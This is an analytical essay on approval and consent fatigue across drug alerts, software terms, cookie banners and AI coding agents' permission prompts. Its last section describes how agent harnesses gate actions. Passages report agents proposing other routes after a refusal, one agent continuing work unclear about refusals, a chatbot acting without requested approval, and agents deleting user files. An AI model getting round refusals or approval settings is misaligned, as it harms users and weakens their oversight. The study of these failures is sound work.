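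Unlike most researchers, Slight and colleagues checked what doctors did after overriding an alert. They took the 62 prescribers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often and drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. A doctor and a pharmacist judged 338 (68 per cent) appropriate. Many of the others involved combinations that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, such as sildenafil (Viagra) with nitroglycerin, a heart drug.

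In 121 of the 338 appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the right test followed within the time allowed in only 43 of those cases. Counting every kind of promise, prescribers did what they had said in 214 of the 338, so 43 per cent of the original 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed through. These prescribers were the heaviest overriders, so the figure for all doctors may be better. Still, they often seem to have chosen "Will monitor as recommended" just because it was the quickest way to close the alert box.

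A clinician can also override an alert and still act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may go ahead with an order and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing, and the log will still record the alert as overridden. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* followed 154 hospital patients after alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Only three had their drugs changed, but within a day 60 per cent of the patients on the geriatric ward and 45 per cent of those on the orthopaedic ward had a heart tracing or, in a few cases, a change of treatment. Some would have had a tracing anyway, since hospitals do them routinely. Tracings had shown a clearly abnormal rhythm in all three patients whose drugs were changed.

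### Harm to patients

Wrong overrides seem to be more dangerous than right ones. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that counted actual and potential adverse drug events. There were 16.5 events per 100 wrong overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 right ones. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an event were about six times as high after a wrong override. The gap was largest for alerts about kidney function, with 30.8 events per 100 wrong overrides and none after right ones. It was much smaller for dose alerts, at 17.6 compared with 11.1, so even justified decisions to exceed a recommended dose were often followed by an event.

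Reviewers judged about 82 per cent of the overrides in that study to be right. Of every 100 overrides, the 82 right ones preceded about 2.2 events and the 18 wrong ones about 3, so fewer than a fifth of the overrides preceded more than half of the events. This association does not show that the wrong overrides caused the extra events, because the sickest patients may have been both harder to prescribe for and more likely to suffer an event whatever the doctor did. Patients with wrong overrides also spent about two days longer in intensive care. The harm may partly explain the longer stay, but the longer stay also gave more time for harm to occur.

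Most overrides lead to no detected harm. An earlier intensive care study examined more than 47,000 overridden alerts. According to PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government's patient safety site, the great majority of these overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after mistaken overrides. Légat and colleagues found only one study of outcomes for allergy alerts, and in it harm after an override was also infrequent.

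Even if clinicians routinely dismissed alerts that would have saved patients, hospitals with alerts should do somewhat better than hospitals without them, because clinicians accept some alerts. The evidence on this is mixed. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. Alerts about drug interactions changed what clinicians prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimated effect was a 14 per cent reduction in the odds, with a plausible range from a 44 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase. Baysari reports that her team compared hospitals with and without interaction alerts across five Australian sites and found no effect on harm.

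Reviews that cover other kinds of alert are more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' outcomes reported a benefit. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, found moderately strong evidence that systems of this kind reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent harm. Interaction alerts may be less useful than other kinds, in which case Herley's argument about security advice would apply to them quite well.

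### Knowledge or inattention

An override log records what a clinician decided but not how. The doctor who overrides the potassium alert may have checked the blood test before she placed the order. If so, she had already decided when the box appeared, and closing it in half a second does not show that her effective capacity was reduced. The gene-guided alerts fit this reading. Clinicians overrode them mostly for patients who had already taken the drug, and less often when the patient's genetic type carried a greater risk. In Seoul, too, doctors overrode 57 per cent of alerts about the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent of those about the least ill, though the two groups also needed different drugs.

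The Birmingham figures are harder to explain by knowledge alone. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of allergy alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8 per cent when the hospital had no record of this. The rate was 98.7 per cent when the drug was the one on the allergy list, and 98.5 per cent when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Prescribers who weighed each alert would surely have stopped more often in the riskier cases. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often see the alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the system's default. Masud and colleagues accept that automatic overriding may explain much of the pattern.

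Even these figures are somewhat uncertain, because patients may have taken the drug safely at another hospital. Doctors who read the allergy list before prescribing also avoid many dangerous orders, so a disproportionate share of the remaining alerts are about orders they have already thought through.

Stronger evidence would link the number of alerts to mistakes. Ancker and colleagues cite one study that did this for alerts about interactions with the blood thinner warfarin. Expert reviewers identified the inappropriate overrides, and the only factor associated with them was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The study does not prove that the extra alerts caused the mistakes, because patients who set off many alerts at once tend to be complicated to treat, which could also lead to mistakes.

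## Consent forms and cookie banners accepted unread

Nearly everyone who joins a website or installs a program agrees to the terms without reading them. They run to several thousand words on dozens of subjects, and the user can't change any of the terms. A drug alert, by contrast, gives a doctor a sentence or two about one danger, and she can change the prescription and carry on.

The time it takes to read terms explains some of this. A typical set has about 4,300 words and takes an adult around 16 minutes to read. If the developer's time is worth $40 an hour, reading it costs her $10.67, about 21 times as much as her 45-second review of a deletion request. She can't negotiate, so reading is useful only if she might find something that would make her reject the terms. If one set in 1,000 contains such a clause, then even if she were certain to spot it, reading would be worthwhile only if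 the clause would cost her more than about $10,700.

Internet users also get many such requests. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every new site she visited. That is over half an hour a day, which is all the time the developer has to review her agents' requests.

A customer who declines the terms of her bank's app can't use it, so in practice she presses "I agree" to open the app. Each time she agrees, she gets what she came for. Years of this could teach her to press "agree" whenever she sees small print above two buttons. This would be a habit in Vance and colleagues' sense, and it can operate alongside habituation.

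### How many people open the terms

Economists have argued that if enough shoppers read the terms and avoid sellers with bad ones, sellers will offer decent terms to everybody, and other shoppers can safely skip them. This is known as the informed-minority argument. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested whether that minority exists by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

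The study recorded which web pages people opened, so it would have missed anyone who read the licence while installing the program. But a shopper who reads it after paying puts much less pressure on sellers, and the argument depends on that pressure.

Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* followed 47,399 households to 81 software retailers to test a proposal to make licences more prominent. The proposal came from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model legal principles. More prominent disclosure made people about 0.36 per cent more likely to view a licence. The main deterrent was the effort of reading and understanding a licence, rather than opening it.

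### The first-born clause

These studies can't show whether skipping the terms was a mistake, because most of the terms were probably harmless. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, avoided this problem by writing terms that nobody should accept. They invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Under one clause, quoted in Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, users agreed "to immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Other clauses allowed it to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers.

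Of the students, 74 per cent took a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. Students could not skip the terms of service this way, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on a document that takes 15 to 17 minutes to read. The privacy policy was accepted by 97 per cent of students and the terms by 93 per cent.

This is one of the few consent studies that comes close to measuring a detection rate, because every student was given terms that deserved refusal. Seven per cent refused, but even that overstates how many spotted the problem. Since 98 per cent missed the planted clauses, most of those who refused must have had some other reason. Those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms, but this doesn't prove that reading made them refuse, since wary people may both read more and refuse more.

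Some students may have seen the clause and taken it for a joke, since no court would enforce it. Others may have assumed that a university would not let them sign up for anything dangerous. The clauses on sharing data with employers are harder to explain this way, because a real company might include them. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a later test on 500 people aged 50 and over, in which the terms required a kidney or other spare organ in exchange for the service. The older group was only somewhat more careful, though the two tests used different clauses.

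### What makes a dialog look like a licence

The best evidence that clicking accept is a learned response comes from a field experiment on 80,000 people who had chosen to install an online privacy tool. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each user one of twelve versions of a typical consent dialog. The versions differed in details such as whether the request was polite and whether the button text made clear that the decision was voluntary.

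Polite requests and buttons that pointed to a free choice both lowered the share of users who consented, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would persuade people. Users accepted more readily the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long text shown when someone installs a program. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people had become so used to boxes they had to accept that they accepted anything that looked similar. They used response times and whether users opened the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones.

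Another explanation doesn't depend on habit. When a button's label makes plain that taking part is voluntary, people learn that they can say no and carry on, which they don't learn from "accept". Users who would rather not consent might then refuse, which would be a sensible response to the label. Both explanations probably apply, and both imply that some people will accept a dialog that looks like a licence agreement when they would have refused a plain question. The privacy tool's users also presumably cared more than most people about their data, which makes their automatic acceptance more striking.

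### Forms in hospitals and clinical trials

A patient about to have an operation has far more at stake than someone joining a social network, and usually has a person in the room to answer questions. In a study published in 1980, Barrie Cassileth and colleagues tested 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms for chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery. Only 60 per cent understood the purpose and nature of the treatment, 55 per cent could name even one major risk, and 40 per cent said they had read the form carefully. Those who had read it less carefully remembered less. Lavelle-Jones and colleagues reported in 1993 that 69 per cent of 265 British surgical patients admitted they had not read the form before signing it.

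Many volunteers in clinical trials also do not fully understand what they have agreed to. Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies in 2015 and found that about three quarters of participants knew they could withdraw at any time, but only 55 per cent could name at least one risk. Only 52 per cent understood that chance would decide which treatment they got.

Some of these people may have understood the risks and then forgotten them, as may Murtagh and colleagues' stroke patients. Cassileth's figure on careful reading depends on patients' honesty rather than their memory for medical facts, and people are more likely to exaggerate how carefully they read than to understate it.

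Neither hospital study compared first-time signers with experienced ones, so they don't show whether people who sign such forms often read them less. Even a finding that experienced patients read less would not show that frequent signing was the cause. A woman signing for her fifth round of chemotherapy has heard the risks four times and may skip the form for that reason. A more informative study would compare patients who all face an unfamiliar procedure but differ in how many forms they have signed for other things.

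### Length and repetition

A long text takes a lot of effort to read, even for a person who has never seen one before, whereas repetition weakens attention even to a single line. Shorter forms would help with the first problem and fewer forms with the second.

The clearest evidence on length alone comes from a trial of early treatment for HIV. Christine Grady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned clinics to use either the standard consent form or a much shorter one, and tested more than 4,000 participants. Those who got the short form understood about as much as the others. The short form saved everyone time, but length can't have been the main obstacle to these volunteers' understanding. In both groups, the staff's explanations may also have made up for whatever people missed in the form.

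Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that students who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms. This is consistent with an effect of length, but it is a correlation between self-reports, and people may feel overloaded as much by the number of policies they have already seen as by the length of this one. Böhme and Köpsell's result suggests that repetition matters, since the effect varied with how closely the dialog resembled something familiar.

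Surgical consent forms are long and most patients rarely see one, while cookie banners are short and people see them every day. People routinely leave both unread, so a form does not have to be both long and frequently repeated to go unread. Properly separating the effects of length and repetition would require an experiment that gave people either a short or a long form, as either their first or their twentieth of the day.

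### Experiments on cookie banners

Cookies are small files that websites store on a person's device, some to keep a shopping basket working and others to track the person across sites for advertising. European law requires consent for most tracking cookies, and the resulting banners are probably the approval requests that ordinary people answer most often. Researchers can easily vary the banners at random, so they have been able to measure how much the design affects people's answers.

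Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website over four months. In the first experiment, they varied the banner's position for 14,135 visitors. More people responded to it at the lower left, perhaps because it covered more of the text there. In the second, they varied the choices offered. More visitors accepted tracking when offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately, and highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance had a large effect. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if every box started unticked.

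Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie banners as they browsed. Even when the banner contained no tricks, they accepted all cookies more than half the time.

The German site counted visitors as refusing if they ignored the unticked boxes or just pressed the button to continue. When a banner gave "accept all" and "reject all" equal prominence, visitors had to pick one, and many picked "accept all". Neither figure reliably measures how many people want tracking, because a site can record consent from almost everyone or almost no one by changing what happens when people don't think about the question.

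Hiding the option to refuse behind an extra click raised acceptance more than any other trick Farronato and colleagues tested. An earlier, small field experiment with 40 people found that taking the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In that experiment, people consented at the same rate whether the banner sat at the edge of the page or blocked it, so they weren't accepting simply because something was in their way. An extra click takes about a second, so the decisions it changed can't have rested on a firm view about privacy.

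Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, showed consent dialogs to 150 university students in two countries and then asked what they thought of their choices. Some of the dialogs had a highlighted default button that agreed to every purpose at once. Students who saw that button accepted cookies for more purposes, were worse at remembering what they had accepted, and regretted it more often. Regret helps separate two kinds of quick acceptance. A person who clicks without looking and doesn't mind may have had a settled preference, while one who regrets it clicked because of the button. An experiment with 150 students can show that the second kind exists, but it is weak evidence of how common it is in the general population.

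### European rules on repeated requests

The legal basis for cookie banners is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 European Union law that has required consent since it was amended in 2009. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Each website therefore has to ask for consent separately, and more than 60 per cent of popular European sites came to display a notice.

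In guidelines adopted in 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, warned of "click fatigue". When people face consent requests too often, it wrote, "the actual warning effect of consent mechanisms is diminishing", and they stop reading the questions. The Board called this a particular risk because companies ask for consent to things that would otherwise be unlawful. It left the companies to find a solution, although a company that makes money from tracking has little reason to want people to think harder about it.

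The European Commission proposed new rules for cookie banners on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, sites would have to let people refuse with a single click or something equally simple, and could not ask again for the same purpose within six months. Sites would also have to obey a signal from the browser, so a person could state her choice once and avoid most banners. In February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, strongly supported the aim of tackling consent fatigue and welcomed the plan to use technical signals.

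The member states agreed their own version in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, without the browser signal. It keeps one-click refusal, a wait of at least four months before a site may ask again for a refused purpose, and six purposes that need no consent, including a site's own anonymous visitor counts and the measurement of advertisements that match only the page on display (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Germany and France had opposed the signal, warning that it would harm European business (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany also considered a three-month wait long enough and voted against the text, as did Austria and Estonia. The privacy organisation noyb had supported the signal in an open letter from a coalition of 19 signatories, which asked the EU to "kill the cookie banner".

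None of these cookie provisions is law. The Council's text, document 14756/26, is a negotiating position, and talks cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The Council's rules would be part of a directive, so member states would have 24 months after it takes effect to write them into national law. That puts the deadline in 2029 at the earliest, and the existing consent rules apply until then. Another part of the omnibus has been in force since July 2026, but it postpones duties under the EU's AI Act and doesn't affect cookies.

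Requiring sites to wait after a refusal matters more than whether the wait is four months or six. At present, someone who accepts may not see the banner again for months, while someone who refuses can be asked again on her next visit. Suppose she means to refuse but clicks "accept" by mistake one time in ten. If a site asks her every day for a month, the chance that she accepts at least once is 96 per cent. If it may ask only three times a year, the chance over the year is 27 per cent, and if twice, 19 per cent. Either limit would remove most of the advantage a site gains by asking repeatedly. However, she could still see a banner on every new site, and a limit on each site would not address the habit she learns from all of them together.

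### Relying on someone else

Signing a form without reading it can be reasonable. Hotel guests don't check the wiring because they trust building inspectors, the owner's concern for the hotel's reputation, and the courts if there is a fire. A patient who signs unread may similarly be trusting a surgeon who has explained the operation, has a duty of care and would face an inquiry if things went wrong. On this view, the signature only records a decision she made in conversation, and testing her memory of the form doesn't measure how well she made that decision.

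The defence of accepting terms unread is strong for ordinary surgery, and it also covers NameDrop's claim on first-born children, which would never have been legally enforceable. It works when the patient relies on someone who knows the risks and wants roughly what the patient wants, but Miss T relied on hospital staff who had misinformed her.

Relying on the doctor is riskier in a clinical trial than in ordinary care. Trials are designed to answer a scientific question, so chance or a fixed protocol may determine a participant's treatment, whereas her own doctor would choose it to suit her. In the 1980s Appelbaum, the psychiatrist behind the four abilities, and his colleagues used the term "therapeutic misconception" for the failure to recognise this difference. About 38 per cent of participants in the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled had this misconception.

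Reputation protects consumers even when nobody reads the terms in advance, provided that journalists, campaigners or angry customers eventually find the bad clause. This lends some support to the informed-minority argument, since one reporter who reads the terms can warn a million people. But reputation works best when the company is large and somebody notices the harm. A person whose browsing history is sold by a data broker will probably never connect the sale with a refused loan or a higher price.

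The argument that people can reasonably accept terms unread because regulators have vetted them is weakest for cookie banners. Regulators ban some practices outright, but the law lets individuals decide on most tracking, and their consent makes it lawful. If a user accepts because she assumes a regulator has approved the tracking, it becomes lawful without either of them having examined it.

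## How often AI agents ask, and how people respond in daily use

Approving an AI agent's request can immediately delete a folder or send a file to a stranger, whereas someone who accepts a cookie banner unread may never notice any effect. Most of the evidence on how people answer these requests comes from programmers, because coding agents are the most common agents that work directly on people's own computers.

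### From proposed command to approval request

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The model only produces text, so it writes out a proposed action, such as a command to delete a folder. The harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that repeat this loop hundreds of times.

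The harness first checks each proposed action against a set of rules. One rule might allow any command that lists files, another might block commands that erase a disk, and a third might require the user's permission for any deletion. When a rule requires permission, the harness pauses and shows the user a prompt. She can usually allow the action once, allow it and others like it from then on, or refuse. If she refuses, the harness sends the refusal to the model, which may propose another way of doing the same thing.

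Coding agents differ in when they ask for approval. Of six that Zhong and colleagues compared, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked by default before changing a file in the user's project, and Codex, Cursor and OpenCode did not. The same job can therefore produce many more requests in one product than in another.

Across products, approval prompts usually show the command but not what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the old and new words. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that made the edit. Choosing it would have let the agent edit files with `sed -i` in future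 without asking.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some consumer products ask only "Allow this action?", and looking at such a prompt for longer would not help.

### What sets these requests apart

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of decisions a busy agent user faces at dozens or hundreds a day. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also reports in its economic research that users average 20 hours a week in it. Someone who spreads those hours over five days and gets 100 requests a day has to answer one about every two and a half minutes, usually while doing something else. If she runs several agents, they don't coordinate their requests.

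The user also wants to say yes, because she gave the agent the task and it sits idle until she responds. Windows prompts also followed something the user had just done, but a person installs a program only now and then, while an agent may propose its next command within seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who said that approving each step defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

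Refusing requests can also leave people uncertain. Another programmer in that study refused several requests from Codex, then noticed that it had stopped asking but was still working, and could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

### Approvals of commands and of plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Anthropic did not say how many prompts or what period either figure covers, so the difference could come from a change in the users, the prompts or the agent.

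Like any approval rate, 97 per cent does not show how many harmful requests users caught. They may have refused some of the other 3 per cent for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the agent misunderstanding the task.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate for commands as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Its better evidence is a comparison with plans, which Claude Code can write and submit for approval before it starts work. Users approved only 61 per cent of plans, rejecting them thirteen times as often as commands.

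The comparison shows that Claude Code users as a group are willing to refuse the agent's proposals and able to find fault with them. If they trusted the agent blindly, they would have approved both plans and commands at high rates. But plans differ from commands in much more than how often they appear. A plan is mostly in ordinary language, comes before the work starts, and concerns what the user wants, which she knows best. She may reject a safe plan because she has thought of something to add.

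Approving a plan also makes the later commands more likely to deserve approval. A developer with perfect judgment might reject two versions of a plan, accept the third, and then approve all thirty commands the agent proposes to carry it out. She would have approved a third of the plans and all of the commands. The gap between 61 and 97 per cent is consistent with inattention, but attentive users would also produce a gap. Anthropic tested for inattention more directly by including a dangerous command among the prompts it showed to 1,053 paid testers.

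### Standing permissions and sessions without prompts

Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts or none. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let certain shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Most of these rules seem very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any use of a programming language such as Python. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Allowing all Python commands amounts to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. At some time, 62 per cent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that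 bypasses permission checks, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These choices affect how to interpret the 97 per cent approval rate, which covers only the prompts that people still see. If users have already exempted their most routine commands, the remaining requests are probably more unusual and more often deserve refusal, which makes the high rate more worrying. But the people who find prompts most pointless may have switched them off, leaving a more careful group to answer the rest.

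A standing permission may be a careful decision or a hurried one. A developer who works on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it may sensibly bypass every check. Another who clicks "don't ask again" at the fortieth prompt, to get back to her work, has made one hurried decision that covers hundreds of later ones. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these cases.

Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It sells the agent, and an agent that seldom stops can do more work. It published the figures to explain why automated review, in which a model decides whether an action may go ahead, would replace most prompts by default for new sessions on several of its plans. Outsiders cannot check the figures, but they are still credible as counts, partly because the extent of bypassing reflects poorly on the protection in Anthropic's own product, and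 partly because independent researchers have heard similar accounts from developers.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. About 48 per cent of the 107 said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them, and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers consider an underestimate.

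The interviews suggest that repetition and time pressure are reasons for this. One programmer worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing, and shipped it once it passed a test. A third often approved requests in a rush to finish.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that people may keep approving requests because they are tired and under pressure to deliver, not because they want the actions allowed. A system that learns from a user's past answers what to allow in future could therefore treat these approvals as preferences. It would learn that the developer who clicked through a long run of harmless deletions wants deletions approved, although she clicked through them because she was busy.

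Few of these people say they approve every request in the same way. In the survey, 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent at unexpected requests. This would be a sensible way to divide scarce time if prompts showed which requests were dangerous, but they don't reveal a deletion inside a script. The answers are also self-reported, and people find it hard to notice their own habituation. Interviews can show that programmers blame fatigue and deadlines, but not how much either contributes.

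A larger survey found no clear sign that developers who review code carefully also review their agents' actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action, and 64 per cent often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

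Developers are accountable for their code and can reread it, but many of an agent's actions leave no trace there. Wu and colleagues found that people who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve the more dangerous kinds of action, perhaps because those lists gave them something concrete to check.

Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Lack of awareness therefore does not explain why developers approve things without close review. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some unmeasured difference between the groups probably explains at least part of the gap.

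Some developers may also have replaced approval with monitoring. In the same survey, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work when a mistake unfolds slowly, but it comes too late for a deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

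Wu and colleagues did not ask survey respondents how many requests they received, so they leave it to others to test the hypothesis that review weakens as requests accumulate. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

### Reports of damaged files

Evidence of harm comes mainly from public complaints. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. They came from software bug trackers, social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated damage.

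The researchers then classified the causes, allowing several per report. Model errors contributed to 168 reports, harness failures to 218, and the way users reviewed actions, or had stopped reviewing them, to 105 (36 per cent). Of those 105 reports, 80 involved an agent running with automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that did not give users the information they needed. At least six involved both.

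People who had switched prompts off appear in these reports far more often than people who were misled by a prompt. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. This motive is plausible, but a report that an agent had automatic approval does not show why its owner chose it. One Cursor user had turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

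The classification has no category for someone who saw an informative prompt and approved it without looking. Such cases may be rare, or people may be reluctant to publish them because they would have to admit they approved the action. The reports also cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because people seldom post about sessions that end without trouble, and nobody knows how many there were. Zhong and colleagues were also arguing for a file system they had built, which lets users undo an agent's changes.

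Among the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved permanent loss. Herley's argument for skipping security advice does not cover such losses.

### Seven months of code reviews

Researchers need records of the same reviewers over time to see whether people become less careful with experience, and public code-sharing sites provide them. On these sites, a programmer or an agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or only comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people's reviews of pull requests from five coding agents over 207 days in 2025. They focused on 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total.

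When each person's reviews were put in order and divided into tenths, approvals made up 27.9 per cent of reviews in the first tenth and 42.4 per cent in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, and the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71 to 88 per cent. The rise was uneven, and comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller increase, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of all reviews. Of the reviewers, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less approving and the rest did not change.

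Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell by 28 per cent. The more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to fall (correlation −0.56). The median time between the submission of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues, since the data do not include when reviewers began reading.

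The researchers considered several other explanations. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The median size of the changes stayed about the same, so smaller, easier changes are an unlikely explanation. To separate experience from the passing of time, the researchers fitted a model for each reviewer that included both, and found that experience predicted approval while the date hardly did. This last check is fragile because each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer had written only 17 reviews.

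Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection, because good code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. Better code from the agents would therefore raise approvals, reduce comments and produce the correlation between the two. The comparison with human-written code does not rule this out, because only the agents were receiving regular updates.

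A follow-up on the same data further weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, expected the language of the comments to deteriorate before approvals rose. They examined 10,104 comments using four measures: variety of vocabulary, information per word, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked a question or proposed a change. None declined with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments stayed as specific. This could be because they found fewer problems, or because they read some pull requests properly and approved the rest with little scrutiny.

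Another measure, which compares the overall meaning of texts, showed that each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. The direction of the change varied by reviewer, and reviewers may just have been discussing different code. The three researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the agents' work improved. They suggest counting defects found after approval, which the data do not include.

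The timing also makes habituation in the strict sense an unlikely main cause. Half of these reviewers wrote no more than 17 reviews in up to seven months, and no two pull requests look alike. In Vance and colleagues' experiments, people's attention partly recovered overnight and increased when a prompt looked different. Learned trust, justified or not, fits such widely spaced reviews better. The study is good evidence that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience with the agent, but weak evidence that they stop checking it. It provides little evidence about permission prompts, which arrive hundreds of times as often.

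### Consumer and always-on agents

Outside programming, researchers know more about what agents ask than about how people answer. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a web browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

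Claude's chatbot let users mark an action as "Needs approval", but it sometimes allowed such actions without asking. In one case it created an email draft after classing the action as needing no approval, according to the browser's technical log. Someone who relied on that setting would believe that she had seen every request, and an approval rate calculated from the prompts she saw would leave out the actions allowed without asking her.

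In a survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 68 per cent of 2,026 American adults said they used an agent for a personal task at least once a week (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested. In an Accenture survey, one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval (Hale, 2026, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*). *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports that experience with AI and pressure in people's lives predict who is ready to hand over control first. If so, the people with the least time to judge approval requests would be among the first to receive them.

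The students who worried about app permissions still approved them, so stated caution doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code, but no company seems to have published comparable figures for consumer agents.

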